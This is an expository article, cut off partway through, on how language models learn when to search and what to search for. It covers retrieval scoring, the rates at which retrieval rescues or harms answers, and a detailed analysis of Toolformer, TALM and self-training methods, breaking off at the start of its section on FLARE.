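# How language models learn when to search and what to search for

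## What a model with a search tool has to decide

A large language model generates text by continuing the text it has received. When developers connect one to a search tool, the model can pause, send a query to a search engine, and continue with the results added to its input. Searching can supply facts that the model lacks, but it takes time and costs money, and a bad result can spoil an answer that would otherwise have been right. So the model, or the software around it, needs some rule for when to search and what to search for. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) described the most common rule of the time, which was to search once, at the start, using the user's own words. Much of the research since then has tried to get the model itself to choose when to search and what to search for.

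A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given all the text so far, and the software picks one and appends it. Several search methods treat a low next-token probability as a sign that the model may be about to make a mistake.

### Parametric knowledge and where it runs out

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts its training text well. A lot of factual information ends up in the weights as a by-product. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights without looking anything up. A closed-book answer, one given without retrieved text, is enough for a question such as "What is the capital of France?"

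Answering from memory works badly for facts that few people write about. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, and found that models were more accurate when there were more such documents. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built a test with many questions about obscure people, places and works. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a 20-billion-parameter model scored 16% and the much larger GPT-3 scored only 19%.

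Those are old models, and the explanation has changed since. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 newer models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. When given the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models supplied the missing fact in 95–98% of cases. Without that context, and without reasoning first, they could not reliably answer questions about 25–33% of the facts, and they had the most trouble with rare ones. So when the strongest models fail to answer a question, they have often stored the fact but cannot recall it. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models held but could not state directly, so longer reasoning can sometimes be an alternative to searching.

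Exact dates and numbers are hard for a model because it can't work them out from other facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses birthdays as a standard example of an arbitrary fact. Models seldom get Einstein's wrong because people mention it so often, but they are less reliable on birthdays that hardly appear in the training text. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 short factual questions, including one that asks for the full birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. Without tools, GPT-5 answered 50.9% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.3%; with tools, results were nearly perfect. The set deliberately favours questions that earlier models got wrong, so these scores don't measure error rates in everyday use. By December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 72.1% on the same test, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025).

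Better recall cannot help with events that happened after the training data ends. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested six models on such events without outside sources, and they answered between 1.3% and 10.0% of the questions correctly. Models have more room to infer facts that change over time. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered 24 of 103 questions about values that had changed since its training. But a model may state the old value it learned, and the question may give no hint that this value is out of date.

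### What happens in one search call

A search call is one query sent to the search tool, with the result that comes back. Beforehand, somebody has cut a collection of text into passages, often about a paragraph each, and indexed them. The call then goes like this:

1. The model writes a query. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, have the model put it between two special markers. The closing marker is the trigger, the signal that starts the search call, and the surrounding program pauses generation there.
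2. The program hands the query to the retriever, the component that takes a query and returns ranked passages from the collection.
3. The retriever scores the passages against the query and returns the best few. Search-R1 uses three.
4. The program pastes those passages into the model's input, and generation resumes.

Retrieved passages affect the model's next-token probabilities in the same way as the user's question does, without changing its weights. A misleading passage can therefore cause the model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly. Generating an answer with retrieved passages in the input is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

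Retrievers mostly score passages in one of two ways. BM25, an older method that involves no training, matches words. Its score for a query $q$ and a passage $p$ is

$$\text{score}(q,p)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,p)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,p)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|p|}{L}\right)}$$

Here $f(t,p)$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in the passage $p$, $|p|$ is the passage's length, $L$ is the average passage length in the collection, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants that the operator chooses. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is large for words that few passages contain, so a match on an unusual surname adds far more to the score than a match on "founder". The fraction levels off as $f$ grows, so the tenth occurrence of a word adds very little.

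The alternative is to compare embeddings. A neural network turns the query and each passage into separate lists of numbers, typically several hundred long, and the score is usually the dot product or cosine of the two lists. Training makes the lists for a question and a passage that answers it more similar, even if the two share no words. Mallen and colleagues found that Contriever, an embedding retriever, did better than BM25 on their questions overall, but BM25 did better on the most obscure subjects, where an exact match on an unusual name is probably the best clue available.

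### The four decisions

Jiang and colleagues quote the question "Why did the founder of Versus die?" from a public test set. Versus was a label of the Versace fashion house. Gianni Versace founded it, and a gunman killed him in Miami Beach in 1997. This is a multi-hop question, meaning that answering it requires combining facts from two or more passages. Here, those facts are the founder's name and the cause of his death.

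A system that always retrieves fetches a fixed number of passages for every question, even when none are needed. The query is usually the question itself, so here the retriever gets the words "founder", "Versus" and "die". The top passage may describe the fashion label, or it may describe a court case, because "versus" is an ordinary English word. A passage about the shooting will probably rank low because it is unlikely to mention Versus. A query such as "Gianni Versace death" would find that passage, but the user's question doesn't include his name.

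That rule fixes four decisions before the user asks a question: whether to search, when to search while answering, what query to use, and when to stop. Adaptive retrieval makes at least some of these decisions case by case.

Whether to search depends on the model as much as on the question. A frontier model can probably answer the Versus question closed-book, since the murder was world news, but a small model may not be able to. To decide well, a model needs self-knowledge, the ability to tell which questions it can answer correctly closed-book. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested commercial products on a mixture of textbook questions (which agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms) and questions about two days' news (which precious metal fell by Rs 3,900 per 10 grams in New Delhi). GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of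 the news questions and 1% of the textbook ones. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, although it was right in 38 of the 39 cases where it did. Failing to search when the answer needs outside information is called under-search. The results slightly overstate how well GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast judge when to search, because 117 of the 200 news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", compared with one of the textbook questions.

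Timing matters when an answer takes more than one step. The second search about Versus is useful only once the model has the founder's name. Some systems search at fixed intervals, every sentence or every 16 tokens, so they search at the right moment partly by luck. FLARE, proposed by Jiang and colleagues, instead searches when a drafted sentence contains a low-probability token.

As for the query, write $x$ for the user's input and $y_{<t}$ for everything the model has generated before step $t$. Retrieving once with the user's question sends $q=x$. An adaptive system can send

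$$q_t=\text{qry}(x,\,y_{<t})$$

where qry is whatever procedure writes the query. As soon as the model has written "Gianni Versace", the next query can include the name. Some questions need a longer chain. Google DeepMind gives one that asks for the sum of three boxers' birth years and identifies each man only by his Olympic record, so a system has to work out who they are before it can look up when they were born.

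The model also has to decide when to stop searching. In *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, Luo (2026) tested the trained Search-R1 model on 200 questions, checking at each stage whether the passages gathered so far were enough to produce the right answer. The share of correct answers was 18.5% with no searches, 34.0% with one, 43.0% with two, 46.0% with three and 47.0% with four. Most of the gain came from the first two searches. When the model decided for itself when to stop, it made 27.3% of its searches when it could already have answered correctly. On 60 questions these extra searches only wasted calls, but on ten the model went on to give a wrong final answer. Making search calls that do not improve the answer is called over-search.

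Developers can write rules for these decisions, in the prompt or in the surrounding software, or they can train the model to make them. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as texts with search calls in useful places. Toolformer, from 2023, produced such examples from ordinary text. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt questions, scores the attempts, and makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next action. One complete attempt, with its reasoning, search calls and final answer, is called a rollout.

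### Rescue and harm

Two rates describe what retrieval does to a set of questions. The rescue rate is the share that a model answers wrongly without retrieval and correctly with it. The harm rate is the share that it answers correctly without retrieval and wrongly with it. Both are shares of all the questions. Mallen and colleagues reported percentages for GPT-3, with one Contriever passage per question, that convert directly into a count of 100:

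| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| **Right closed-book** | 24 | 10 (harmed) |
| **Wrong closed-book** | 17 (rescued) | 49 |

GPT-3 answers 34 questions correctly without retrieval and 41 with it. Retrieval corrects 17 wrong answers but makes 10 right answers wrong, so a model that always chose the better of its two answers would get 51. Whether retrieval helps or harms depends largely on the passage, which contained the right answer for 88% of the questions retrieval corrected and only 14% of those it made wrong.

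Both rates depend heavily on where the passages come from. *Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on the same trivia questions with two sources. When five passages came from a small pool supplied with each question, which usually held the answer, the rescue rate was 33.7% and the harm rate 3.7%. When they came from an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages, the rates were 14.7% and 13.2%, so retrieval barely helped. The larger Qwen3-32B answered more questions correctly without retrieval, which left more correct answers that retrieval could turn wrong. With the Wikipedia index, its harm rate was 15.8% and its rescue rate 9.2%, so always retrieving lowered its accuracy.

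### Test questions and scores

This research repeatedly uses seven public question sets. Jin and colleagues measured the percentage scores below for Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, both without retrieval and after one retrieval of three passages.

| Test set | Questions | Closed-book | One retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Real queries from Google users | 13.4 | 34.9 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia by quiz enthusiasts | 40.8 | 58.5 |
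| PopQA | Templates filled from a database, many on obscure subjects | 14.0 | 39.2 |
| HotpotQA | Multi-hop, by crowd workers | 18.3 | 29.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Multi-hop, from Wikipedia articles | 25.0 | 23.5 |
| MuSiQue | Multi-hop, from chained single-step questions | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| Bamboogle | Multi-hop, a small handwritten set | 12.0 | 20.8 |

A single retrieval adds 18 to 25 points on the first three sets, where one passage is usually enough. It adds much less on the multi-hop sets, and it lowers the score on 2WikiMultihopQA, the source of the Versus question.

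These are exact-match scores. Exact match accepts an answer only if it equals one of the reference answers, usually after the scorer lower-cases both and removes punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If $P$ is the share of the output's words that appear in the reference answer, and $R$ the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the output, then $F_1=2PR/(P+R)$. A model that writes "Versace" where the reference answer is "Gianni Versace" scores 0 on exact match and 0.67 on F1. Mallen and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both use a looser criterion, which requires only that the output contain the reference answer. This allows wordy answers, but also long ones that merely happen to include the right string. A score under one metric is therefore a poor guide to the score under another.

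Most of these experiments search a fixed copy of Wikipedia instead of the live web. Jin and colleagues use a 2018 copy, as does Luo. A fixed copy returns the same passages for the same query every time, which makes comparisons fair, and it spares researchers the search fees for the many queries that reinforcement learning requires. But its text is tidier than the web's, and it never changes, so the standard tests barely cover recent facts, where a model most needs to search. As a compromise, *Retrieved but Not Read* saves ten web results per fact and gives every model the same ones. Pathirage and Srijomkwan let each product use its vendor's live search, so they are comparing whole products, including the search engines.

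## Toolformer: learning search calls from ordinary text

Fine-tuning a model to search requires texts with search calls in useful places, and such texts are rare. Paying people to add the calls is expensive. People also can't see which facts a given model has stored, so they may add calls where it needs no help and omit them where it does. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had the model annotate its own training data instead. They wrote only a handful of demonstrations for each tool, and the model then inserted candidate calls into ordinary web text. They kept a call only if its result helped the same model predict the next few words.

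Toolformer has five tools: a Wikipedia search engine, a question-answering system, a calculator, a calendar and a translator. The search engine ranks text with BM25 and returns short snippets, and the model has to find what it needs in them. The question-answering system, Atlas, is a second language model that does its own retrieval and returns a short answer. Toolformer's largest gains on factual tests came from Atlas rather than the search engine.

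### Making the training text

Write $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the tokens of a web text $x$, and $p_M$ for the probabilities that the model $M$ assigns. The procedure for search calls goes like this:

1. The researchers write a prompt $P(x)$ that contains an instruction, a few short texts with search calls already inserted, and the new text $x$. In one of the demonstrations, a sentence about the flag of Ghana has a search for the meaning of its red stripe just before the words that explain it.
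2. At every position $i$, the program reads off the probability that the model would open a call there, $p_i=p_M(\text{call}\mid P(x),x_{1:i-1})$. It keeps positions where $p_i$ is above a threshold $\tau_s$ of 0.05, and never more than the top five. At each one the model writes up to five different calls, so a text gets at most 25 candidates.
3. The program runs every candidate call and stores the result.
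4. A filter discards the calls whose results do not help the model predict what follows.
5. The program puts the surviving calls, with their results, back into the text at the positions where the model proposed them. The researchers then fine-tune the model on these texts in the ordinary way, by next-token prediction.
6. When the finished model answers a user, the trigger is an arrow, which separates a query from its result. The program interrupts generation there to run the call.

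The model chooses to search before it writes the arrow, when it writes the mark that opens a call. In practice, this mark is an ordinary square bracket.

The texts come from CCNet, a collection of cleaned web pages. The annotated texts match the originals word for word except for the inserted calls, so fine-tuning should not damage the model's general abilities. Schick and colleagues checked this by measuring how well the model predicted unseen text with its calls switched off. It did exactly as well as a copy fine-tuned on the same pages without calls.

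### The filter

The usual measure of how badly a model predicts a text is the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Toolformer uses a weighted version, which starts at the position $i$ of the candidate call:

$$L_i(z)=-\sum_{j=i}^{n}w_{j-i}\,\log p_M(x_j\mid z,\,x_{1:j-1})$$

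Here $z$ is whatever text the program places before $x$. The weights are $\max(0,\,1-0.2t)$ for $t=0,1,2,\dots$, scaled to add up to 1, which gives 1/3, 4/15, 1/5, 2/15 and 1/15 for the first five tokens and zero for later ones. A call therefore scores well only if its information is useful within the next five tokens, which favors calls placed where the model needs them.

Write $c_i$ for the call, $r_i$ for its result, $e(c_i,r_i)$ for the two written out as text, and $\varepsilon$ for an empty text. The filter compares two losses:

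$$L_i^{+}=L_i\big(e(c_i,r_i)\big)\qquad L_i^{-}=\min\big(L_i(\varepsilon),\;L_i(e(c_i,\varepsilon))\big)$$

$L_i^+$ is the loss when the model sees the call and its result. $L_i^-$ is the lower of two losses, one with no call at all and one with a call that returned nothing. The call survives if

$$L_i^{-}-L_i^{+}\ge\tau_f$$

The threshold $\tau_f$ is 1.0 for search and question answering. During this scoring, Toolformer puts the call before the whole text rather than at position $i$. The model has not yet been trained on text with calls, so a call in mid-sentence would make the next words harder to predict, whatever its result contained.

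The threshold removes any call for words that the model could already predict confidently. $L_i^+$ can't be negative, so a call can survive only where $L_i^-$ is at least 1.0. Since the weights add up to 1, the model without the result must have given the next five tokens a weighted geometric mean probability of at most $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. The calls in the training data therefore depend on what the model already knows, which is the main reason to expect that fine-tuning on the data might teach a model when to search.

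### One call, with numbers

Schick and colleagues illustrate the filter with a text about Pittsburgh's nickname. Suppose the text reads "Pittsburgh is also known as the Steel City because of", and the model proposes a call just after "as", asking what other name Pittsburgh has. The tool returns "Steel City". The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Next token | Weight | No call | Call without result | Call with result |
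|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1/3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Steel | 4/15 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| City | 1/5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| because | 2/15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| of | 1/15 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Weighted loss** | | **2.13** | **1.87** | **0.50** |

With natural logarithms, the last column works out as

$$L^{+}=-\left(\tfrac13\ln 0.80+\tfrac{4}{15}\ln 0.80+\tfrac15\ln 0.95+\tfrac{2}{15}\ln 0.10+\tfrac1{15}\ln 0.50\right)\approx 0.50$$

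$L^-$ is the smaller of 2.13 and 1.87, so the difference is $1.87-0.50=1.37$. This is above 1.0, so the filter keeps the call. The word "Steel" accounts for nearly 1.0 of the difference.

The model also proposes asking which country Pittsburgh is in, and the tool returns "United States". Suppose this result lowers the probability of "the" from 0.40 to 0.35 and leaves the other four probabilities the same as with no call. Then $L^+$ is 2.17, which is worse than making no call, so the filter discards the call.

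$L^-$ includes the call without a result because the model sees all of $x$, including the words after position $i$, when it proposes calls. It may therefore write a query that contains the answer, such as "Why is Pittsburgh called the Steel City?" Suppose that this question, with no result, raises the probability of "the" to 0.50, "Steel" to 0.60 and "City" to 0.90. The loss falls to 0.74. If adding the result then lowers it to 0.50, the result has reduced the loss by only 0.24, and the filter discards the call. If the filter compared only against the loss with no call, the reduction would be $2.13-0.50=1.63$, and it would keep the call. The fine-tuned model would then learn to write queries that already contain the information it is trying to find.

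The comparison also has to include the loss with no call. Inserting a question before a text can make the text harder to predict, and without the no-call loss, a result that only offset this effect would look useful.

Schick and colleagues publish scores for some real calls, along with their judgement of whether each was useful. A question about the length of the Nile, placed just before the text gives the figure, scored 2.08. A search about a war memorial called the Flodden Window scored 5.49, because the snippet named the man the text mentions next. A meaningless question that the model generated from the words "The last time I was with" scored −1.23.

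The scores in the middle are less reliable. One page advertised a "fast train to success", and the model searched for that phrase. The search engine returned an irrelevant passage about a 1971 pop single called "Fast Train", but the passage still lowered the loss by 0.92. A threshold of 1.0 narrowly excludes this call, but other calls with irrelevant results probably pass. Schick and colleagues argue that a little of this noise is useful because it teaches the model not to trust every result.

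A stricter threshold gives cleaner data but much less of it. The number of texts with a search call falls from 207,241 at $\tau_f=0.5$ to 60,974 at 1.0 and 13,944 at 2.0. Search still has plenty of examples at any of these settings, but more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

### Results

The researchers applied this method to GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, using up to 25,000 examples per tool. They compared Toolformer with plain GPT-J and with GPT-J fine-tuned on the same pages without calls. The most informative control is Toolformer with its calls disabled. To disable them, the researchers set the probability of the mark that opens a call to zero. Both versions of Toolformer have the same weights, so any difference in score comes from the calls.

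LAMA is a collection of short statements, each with a missing fact. The researchers used three parts of it, SQuAD, Google-RE and T-REx, and kept only the statements in which the gap comes at the end. WebQS (Web Questions) is another set of factual questions. An answer counts as correct if it contains the right word in its first five words on LAMA, or the right answer in its first 20 words on the question sets.

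| | SQuAD | Google-RE | T-REx | WebQS | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 17.8 | 4.9 | 31.9 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| GPT-J, same pages, no calls | 19.2 | 5.6 | 33.2 | 18.4 | 12.2 | 45.6 |
| Toolformer, calls disabled | 22.1 | 6.3 | 34.9 | 18.9 | 12.6 | 46.7 |
| Toolformer | 33.8 | 11.5 | 53.5 | 26.3 | 17.7 | 48.8 |
| OPT (66 billion parameters) | 21.6 | 2.9 | 30.1 | 18.6 | 11.4 | 45.7 |
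| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 26.8 | 7.0 | 39.8 | 29.0 | 22.6 | 65.9 |

Toolformer beat a model about 25 times its size on all three parts of LAMA. But the researchers disabled Wikipedia search because LAMA's statements come from Wikipedia, and Toolformer sent 98.1% of the statements to Atlas, a question-answering model. The scores therefore show that GPT-J had learned to pass questions to a model that was better at answering them and copy its replies.

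The three question sets test search itself. The researchers switched off Atlas, which had been fine-tuned on Natural Questions and would have made the task trivial. Toolformer then used Wikipedia search for 99.3% of the questions. Compared with the disabled control, searching added 7.4 points on WebQS, 5.1 on Natural Questions and only 2.1 on TriviaQA. Each gain is the rescue rate minus the harm rate, so the small gain on TriviaQA could mean that few searches changed anything or that searches spoiled almost as many answers as they corrected. Toolformer stayed below GPT-3 on all three sets. Schick and colleagues mainly blame the search engine, which often returned text that clearly didn't match the query.

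The researchers also repeated the procedure on four smaller models from the GPT-2 family. Tools generally started to help only at around 775 million parameters, but Wikipedia search helped smaller models too, perhaps because it is comparatively easy to use.

Wikipedia search stopped helping when Schick and colleagues moved the method to LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model with much more factual knowledge than GPT-J. Its score fell from 37.0 with calls disabled to 36.6 with search on WebQS, from 27.6 to 26.9 on Natural Questions, and from 60.2 to 57.8 on TriviaQA. Atlas still helped on LAMA, where it raised the T-REx score from 41.8 to 55.5. A BM25 search that helps a weak model can therefore harm a stronger one, much as always retrieving harmed the larger Qwen3 model that Dong and colleagues tested.

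### Whether the model learned when to search

Toolformer's title says that language models can teach themselves to use tools, and its abstract says that the model decides when to call them. The main results can't test whether the model learned when to call a tool, because it called one on nearly every input.

It did so because of a change to decoding. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so the model starts a call only when the opening mark is the most likely token. For the main results, the researchers let a call start whenever the mark was among the ten most likely tokens. They then varied this number, $k$. In the table, $k=0$ means that calls are disabled and $k=1$ is greedy decoding. "Called" and "not called" give the accuracy on the inputs where the model did and didn't make a call.

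| | $k$ | Inputs with a call | Accuracy, all | Called | Not called |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | 0 | 0.0% | 34.9 | – | 34.9 |
| | 1 | 40.3% | 47.8 | 53.0 | 44.3 |
| | 3 | 82.8% | 52.9 | 58.0 | 29.0 |
| | 10 | 98.1% | 53.5 | 54.0 | 22.5 |
| WebQS | 0 | 0.0% | 18.9 | – | 18.9 |
| | 1 | 8.5% | 19.3 | 17.1 | 19.9 |
| | 3 | 99.3% | 26.3 | 26.5 | 6.6 |
| | 10 | 100.0% | 26.3 | 26.4 | – |

Schick and colleagues say that with greedy decoding the model is calibrated "to some extent", meaning that it tends to call when it would otherwise do badly. This is clearly true on T-REx. With calls disabled, the model completed 34.9% of all statements correctly. With calls allowed, it got 44.3% right on the statements where it chose not to call. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so it gives the same answers to those statements when calls are disabled. It would therefore have got only about 21% right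 on the statements where it did call, and calling raised this to 53.0%.

Toolformer chose when to make calls better than chance. When it decided for itself, it made calls on 40.3% of the T-REx statements and its accuracy was 47.8. Calling on a random 40.3% would have given about 42.5, roughly five points less. Calling nearly every time gave 53.5, so the model still skipped many calls that would have helped.

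The results on WebQS are much worse. With greedy decoding, the model searched on 8.5% of the questions and scored 19.3. Searching on nearly all of them would have scored 26.3, and searching on a random 8.5% would have scored about 19.5. (The published figures for greedy decoding are slightly inconsistent, since the accuracies for questions with and without a search average out at 19.7, but this doesn't change the comparison.) So the test that used a real search engine shows no sign that the model chose well when to search, and the model searched far too rarely. The evidence that Toolformer learned when to call a tool comes almost entirely from calls to Atlas.

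On WebQS, raising $k$ from 1 to 3 took the model from almost never searching to almost always searching. The opening mark must have been among the three most likely tokens on nearly every question, but the most likely token on few of them. Whether the model searched therefore depended far more on $k$, which the developers set, than on the question.

The training data probably explains this. A web page runs to hundreds of tokens and contains perhaps one or two surviving calls, so a model trained on such pages will rarely predict the mark that opens a call as the most likely next token. The procedure also drops every page on which no call survives. The model is therefore trained on many positions without a call but never on a whole text that needed none, even though it has to identify short questions that need no search.

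On T-REx, $k=3$ looks like the best setting. Going from $k=3$ to $k=10$ added calls on another 15% of the statements but raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. The model got most of those additional statements wrong with or without the tool, so skipping them saved calls with little loss of accuracy. Schick and colleagues note that calibration disappears for higher values of $k$, because the model did worse than average on the statements where it still made no call, but a call is worth making on such statements only if the tool improves the answer.

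With $k=10$, then, Toolformer is close to a system that always retrieves once, except that the model writes the query. It shows that a model can learn from unlabelled text how to form a search call and use the result, which was new for a general-purpose model in 2023. But the WebQS figures provide little evidence that Toolformer learned the separate skill of deciding case by case whether to search.

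### What a single call leaves out

Toolformer can make at most one call per input. The researchers set this limit to keep the model from getting stuck in a loop of calls. The limit rules out most multi-hop questions, including the one about the founder of Versus.

Lifting the limit would not be enough, because the model proposes all the calls in a training text independently, so the data contains no query that builds on an earlier result. Schick and colleagues saw this problem with questions about facts that change over time, such as which club a footballer plays for. The sensible plan is to get today's date from the calendar and then ask about that date, but Toolformer used the calendar on only 0.2% of these questions.

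Toolformer also cannot revise a query that returns useless results. The filter removes failed calls before training, so the training data contains only searches that worked the first time. Schick and colleagues report that small changes in the input's wording often affect whether the model makes a call.

The model also decides whether to search without accounting for how slow or expensive the call is. During data preparation, a search result has to improve the model's predictions by at least $\tau_f$, but this threshold doesn't depend on the call's speed or price. Methods that penalize searches came later, with reinforcement learning.

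The five-token window may be the hardest limit to remove. The score reflects whether a search result helps predict the next few words of an existing text, but users care whether the final answer is right. A search that finds background for a conclusion three sentences later would score close to zero. Self-RAG, from later in 2023, avoids this by taking its retrieval labels from a stronger model.

### TALM: keeping the calls that lead to right answers

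An earlier method judged calls by the final answer. Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel (2022), in *TALM*, started with a small set of worked examples, each with a question, a tool query, the tool's result and the answer. For Natural Questions they had 150. Training then goes in rounds:

1. The researchers fine-tune the model on the current set of examples.
2. For each question in a much larger set with known answers, the model writes a query, the program runs it, and the model writes an answer. It can try up to 600 times per question, with some randomness so that the queries differ.
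3. If the answer matches the known one closely enough, the whole sequence joins the set of examples for the next round.

After one round of this, the models were clearly more accurate than models trained only on the starting examples, and accuracy kept rising over three rounds. After two rounds, a model with 220 million parameters did better on Natural Questions than a 3-billion-parameter model without a tool. But the search was unusually easy because the index contained only passages that the makers of Natural Questions had marked as containing an answer, so it held far fewer distracting passages than all of Wikipedia does.

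Parisi and colleagues point out that their method is a special case of reinforcement learning. Let $R$ be the reward for an attempt, with $R=1$ if the answer is right and $R=0$ if it is wrong. Training then changes the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R\;\nabla_\theta\log\big(P_\theta(t\mid x)\,P_\theta(y\mid x,t,r)\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is the question, $t$ the query, $r$ the tool's result and $y$ the answer. Wrong attempts have $R=0$ and drop out. What remains is ordinary training on the attempts that succeeded, which is step 1 above. Search-R1, three years later, also scores whole attempts by their final answers.

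TALM's filter fits the user's goal better than Toolformer's does, but it needs questions with known answers, while Toolformer needs only text. TALM's filter also doesn't check whether the model could have answered without the call. If the model already knows the answer, searches anyway and gets it right, the attempt passes the filter and the useless search stays in the training data. This doesn't matter for TALM, because its format includes a tool call for every question, but a model that can choose whether to search can learn from such data to search too often.

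### Self-training without demonstrations

Newer models follow instructions, so developers can describe a search tool in the prompt. One variant of FLARE does this, using instructions and a few examples to get the model to write search calls in Toolformer's inline style. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies* (2023) tested several such methods, including the inline style, and found that they did no better than models without tools. The project took more than 340 experiments with Flan-PaLM, Flan-UL2 and GPT-3, according to Jacovi's *Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)* (2024). Tools didn't noticeably help on questions about rare subjects either, and some methods used up to ten times as many tokens as answering without tools. The researchers made the comparison stricter than usual by giving the models without tools several different prompts, including some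 that had them imagine what the tool would return. These models are old, and none of them had been trained to use tools. Jacovi concludes that such training is the more promising approach.

Some later work uses self-generated data to teach models which tool to use. In *TOOLVERIFIER*, Mekala, Weston and colleagues (2024) used Llama models to generate most of a library of 173 tools, then trained a model to choose between similar ones. In *LLMs in the Imaginarium* (2024), a model practises using tools through simulated trial and error and learns from what they return.

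In *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025) returned to the question of whether a model should call a tool at all. They gave a version of Llama 3 8B trained to follow instructions a short description of a calculator, a BM25 Wikipedia search and a translator, but no examples of their use. The model then answered 10,000 TriviaQA questions and 7,473 school mathematics problems, and could answer with or without the tools. As in TALM, an attempt counted as good if its final answer was correct.

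The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of the model on different selections of these attempts. One copy learned only from correct attempts that used a tool. A second learned from all correct attempts, with or without a tool, and a third only from correct attempts without one. They measured accuracy and the number of tool calls per 100 answers on validation questions:

| Training examples | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA calls | PopQA accuracy | PopQA calls |
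|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 75.8 | 14.5 | 34.2 | 36.2 |
| With a tool | 65.9 | 67.0 | 35.0 | 84.8 |
| Both kinds | 75.9 | 6.6 | 35.7 | 34.7 |
| Without a tool | 77.6 | 1.5 | 33.6 | 9.6 |

The copy that saw only tool use learned to call tools constantly, and it lost ten points on TriviaQA. TALM's filter encourages the same over-searching. Adding correct answers without a call fixed the problem. The second copy searched less than half as often as the prompted model on TriviaQA, and about as often on PopQA, which has more obscure questions. So a model can learn to search selectively from its own attempts if the data includes questions that need no search, which Toolformer's data did not.

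The gain in accuracy was small. The copy trained on both kinds scored 35.3 on PopQA, compared with 31.6 for the original model with a prompt that offered no tools. The scores were 40.6 against 41.1 on Natural Questions, 78.9 against 77.5 on TriviaQA, and 61.3 against 63.2 on the mathematics problems. Each of the three factual test sets has 1,000 questions, so a score of about 35 has a standard error of 1.5 points, and only the PopQA difference is large enough to suggest a real effect. Some of that gain may come from fine-tuning in general, since the copy trained without tools also did better on PopQA than the original model with no tools.

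Poor search results limited what any of these models could gain. The copy trained on both kinds made 35.5 calls per 100 PopQA questions in the test, and 30.1% of the results contained the right answer. Search therefore returned the right answer for about 11 of every 100 questions, and the model presumably already knew some of those answers.

Luo and colleagues also tried a training method that includes the missing comparison with making no call. They selected questions the model had answered correctly with tools available and wrongly without them, roughly the rescued questions, and trained the model to prefer the response with tools. This didn't work well in the version they tested. PopQA accuracy reached 33.5, barely above the 33.1 from prompting with tools, and accuracy on the other three sets fell slightly. One problem is that the preferred text was a single response, so the model got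 no practice in answering from what the tool returned. The selection also left out every question on which a search does harm, so the model had no examples of when not to use the tool.

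## Searching in mid-answer when the next sentence is uncertain

Developers have to fine-tune Toolformer before it can search, and it then makes at most one search call per input. The same year, Jiang and colleagues introduced FLARE (forward-looking active retrieval), which searches as often as necessary while the model writes, without changing the model's weights. The model drafts its next sentence, and the surrounding program searches only if the draft contains a token with a low probability.

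FLARE is one case of what Jiang and colleagues call active retrieval, which covers any method that decides when to search and what to search for in the course of writing an answer. The model writes in steps. At step $t$, the program forms the query $q_t=\text{qry}(x,\,y_{<t})$ from the user's input $x$ and the text so far, and the retriever returns a set of passages $D_{q_t}$. The model then continues the answer:

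$$y_t=\text{LM}([D_{q_t},\,x,\,y_{<t}])$$

The square brackets mean that the program joins the passages, the input and the text so far, in that order. At the first step there is no text yet, so the query is the user's input. Each new set of passages replaces the previous one, because the models of the time could not take in much text at once. A fact from an early search is therefore available later only if the model has written it into the answer. That is often enough, because once the answer contains "The founder of Versus was Gianni Versace", the model no longer needs the passage it came from.

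### Searching at fixed intervals

The simplest way to search more than once is to search on a schedule, either every few tokens or after every sentence. The query is the text the model has just written, so $q_t=y_{t-1}$. What the model knows doesn't affect when the program searches.

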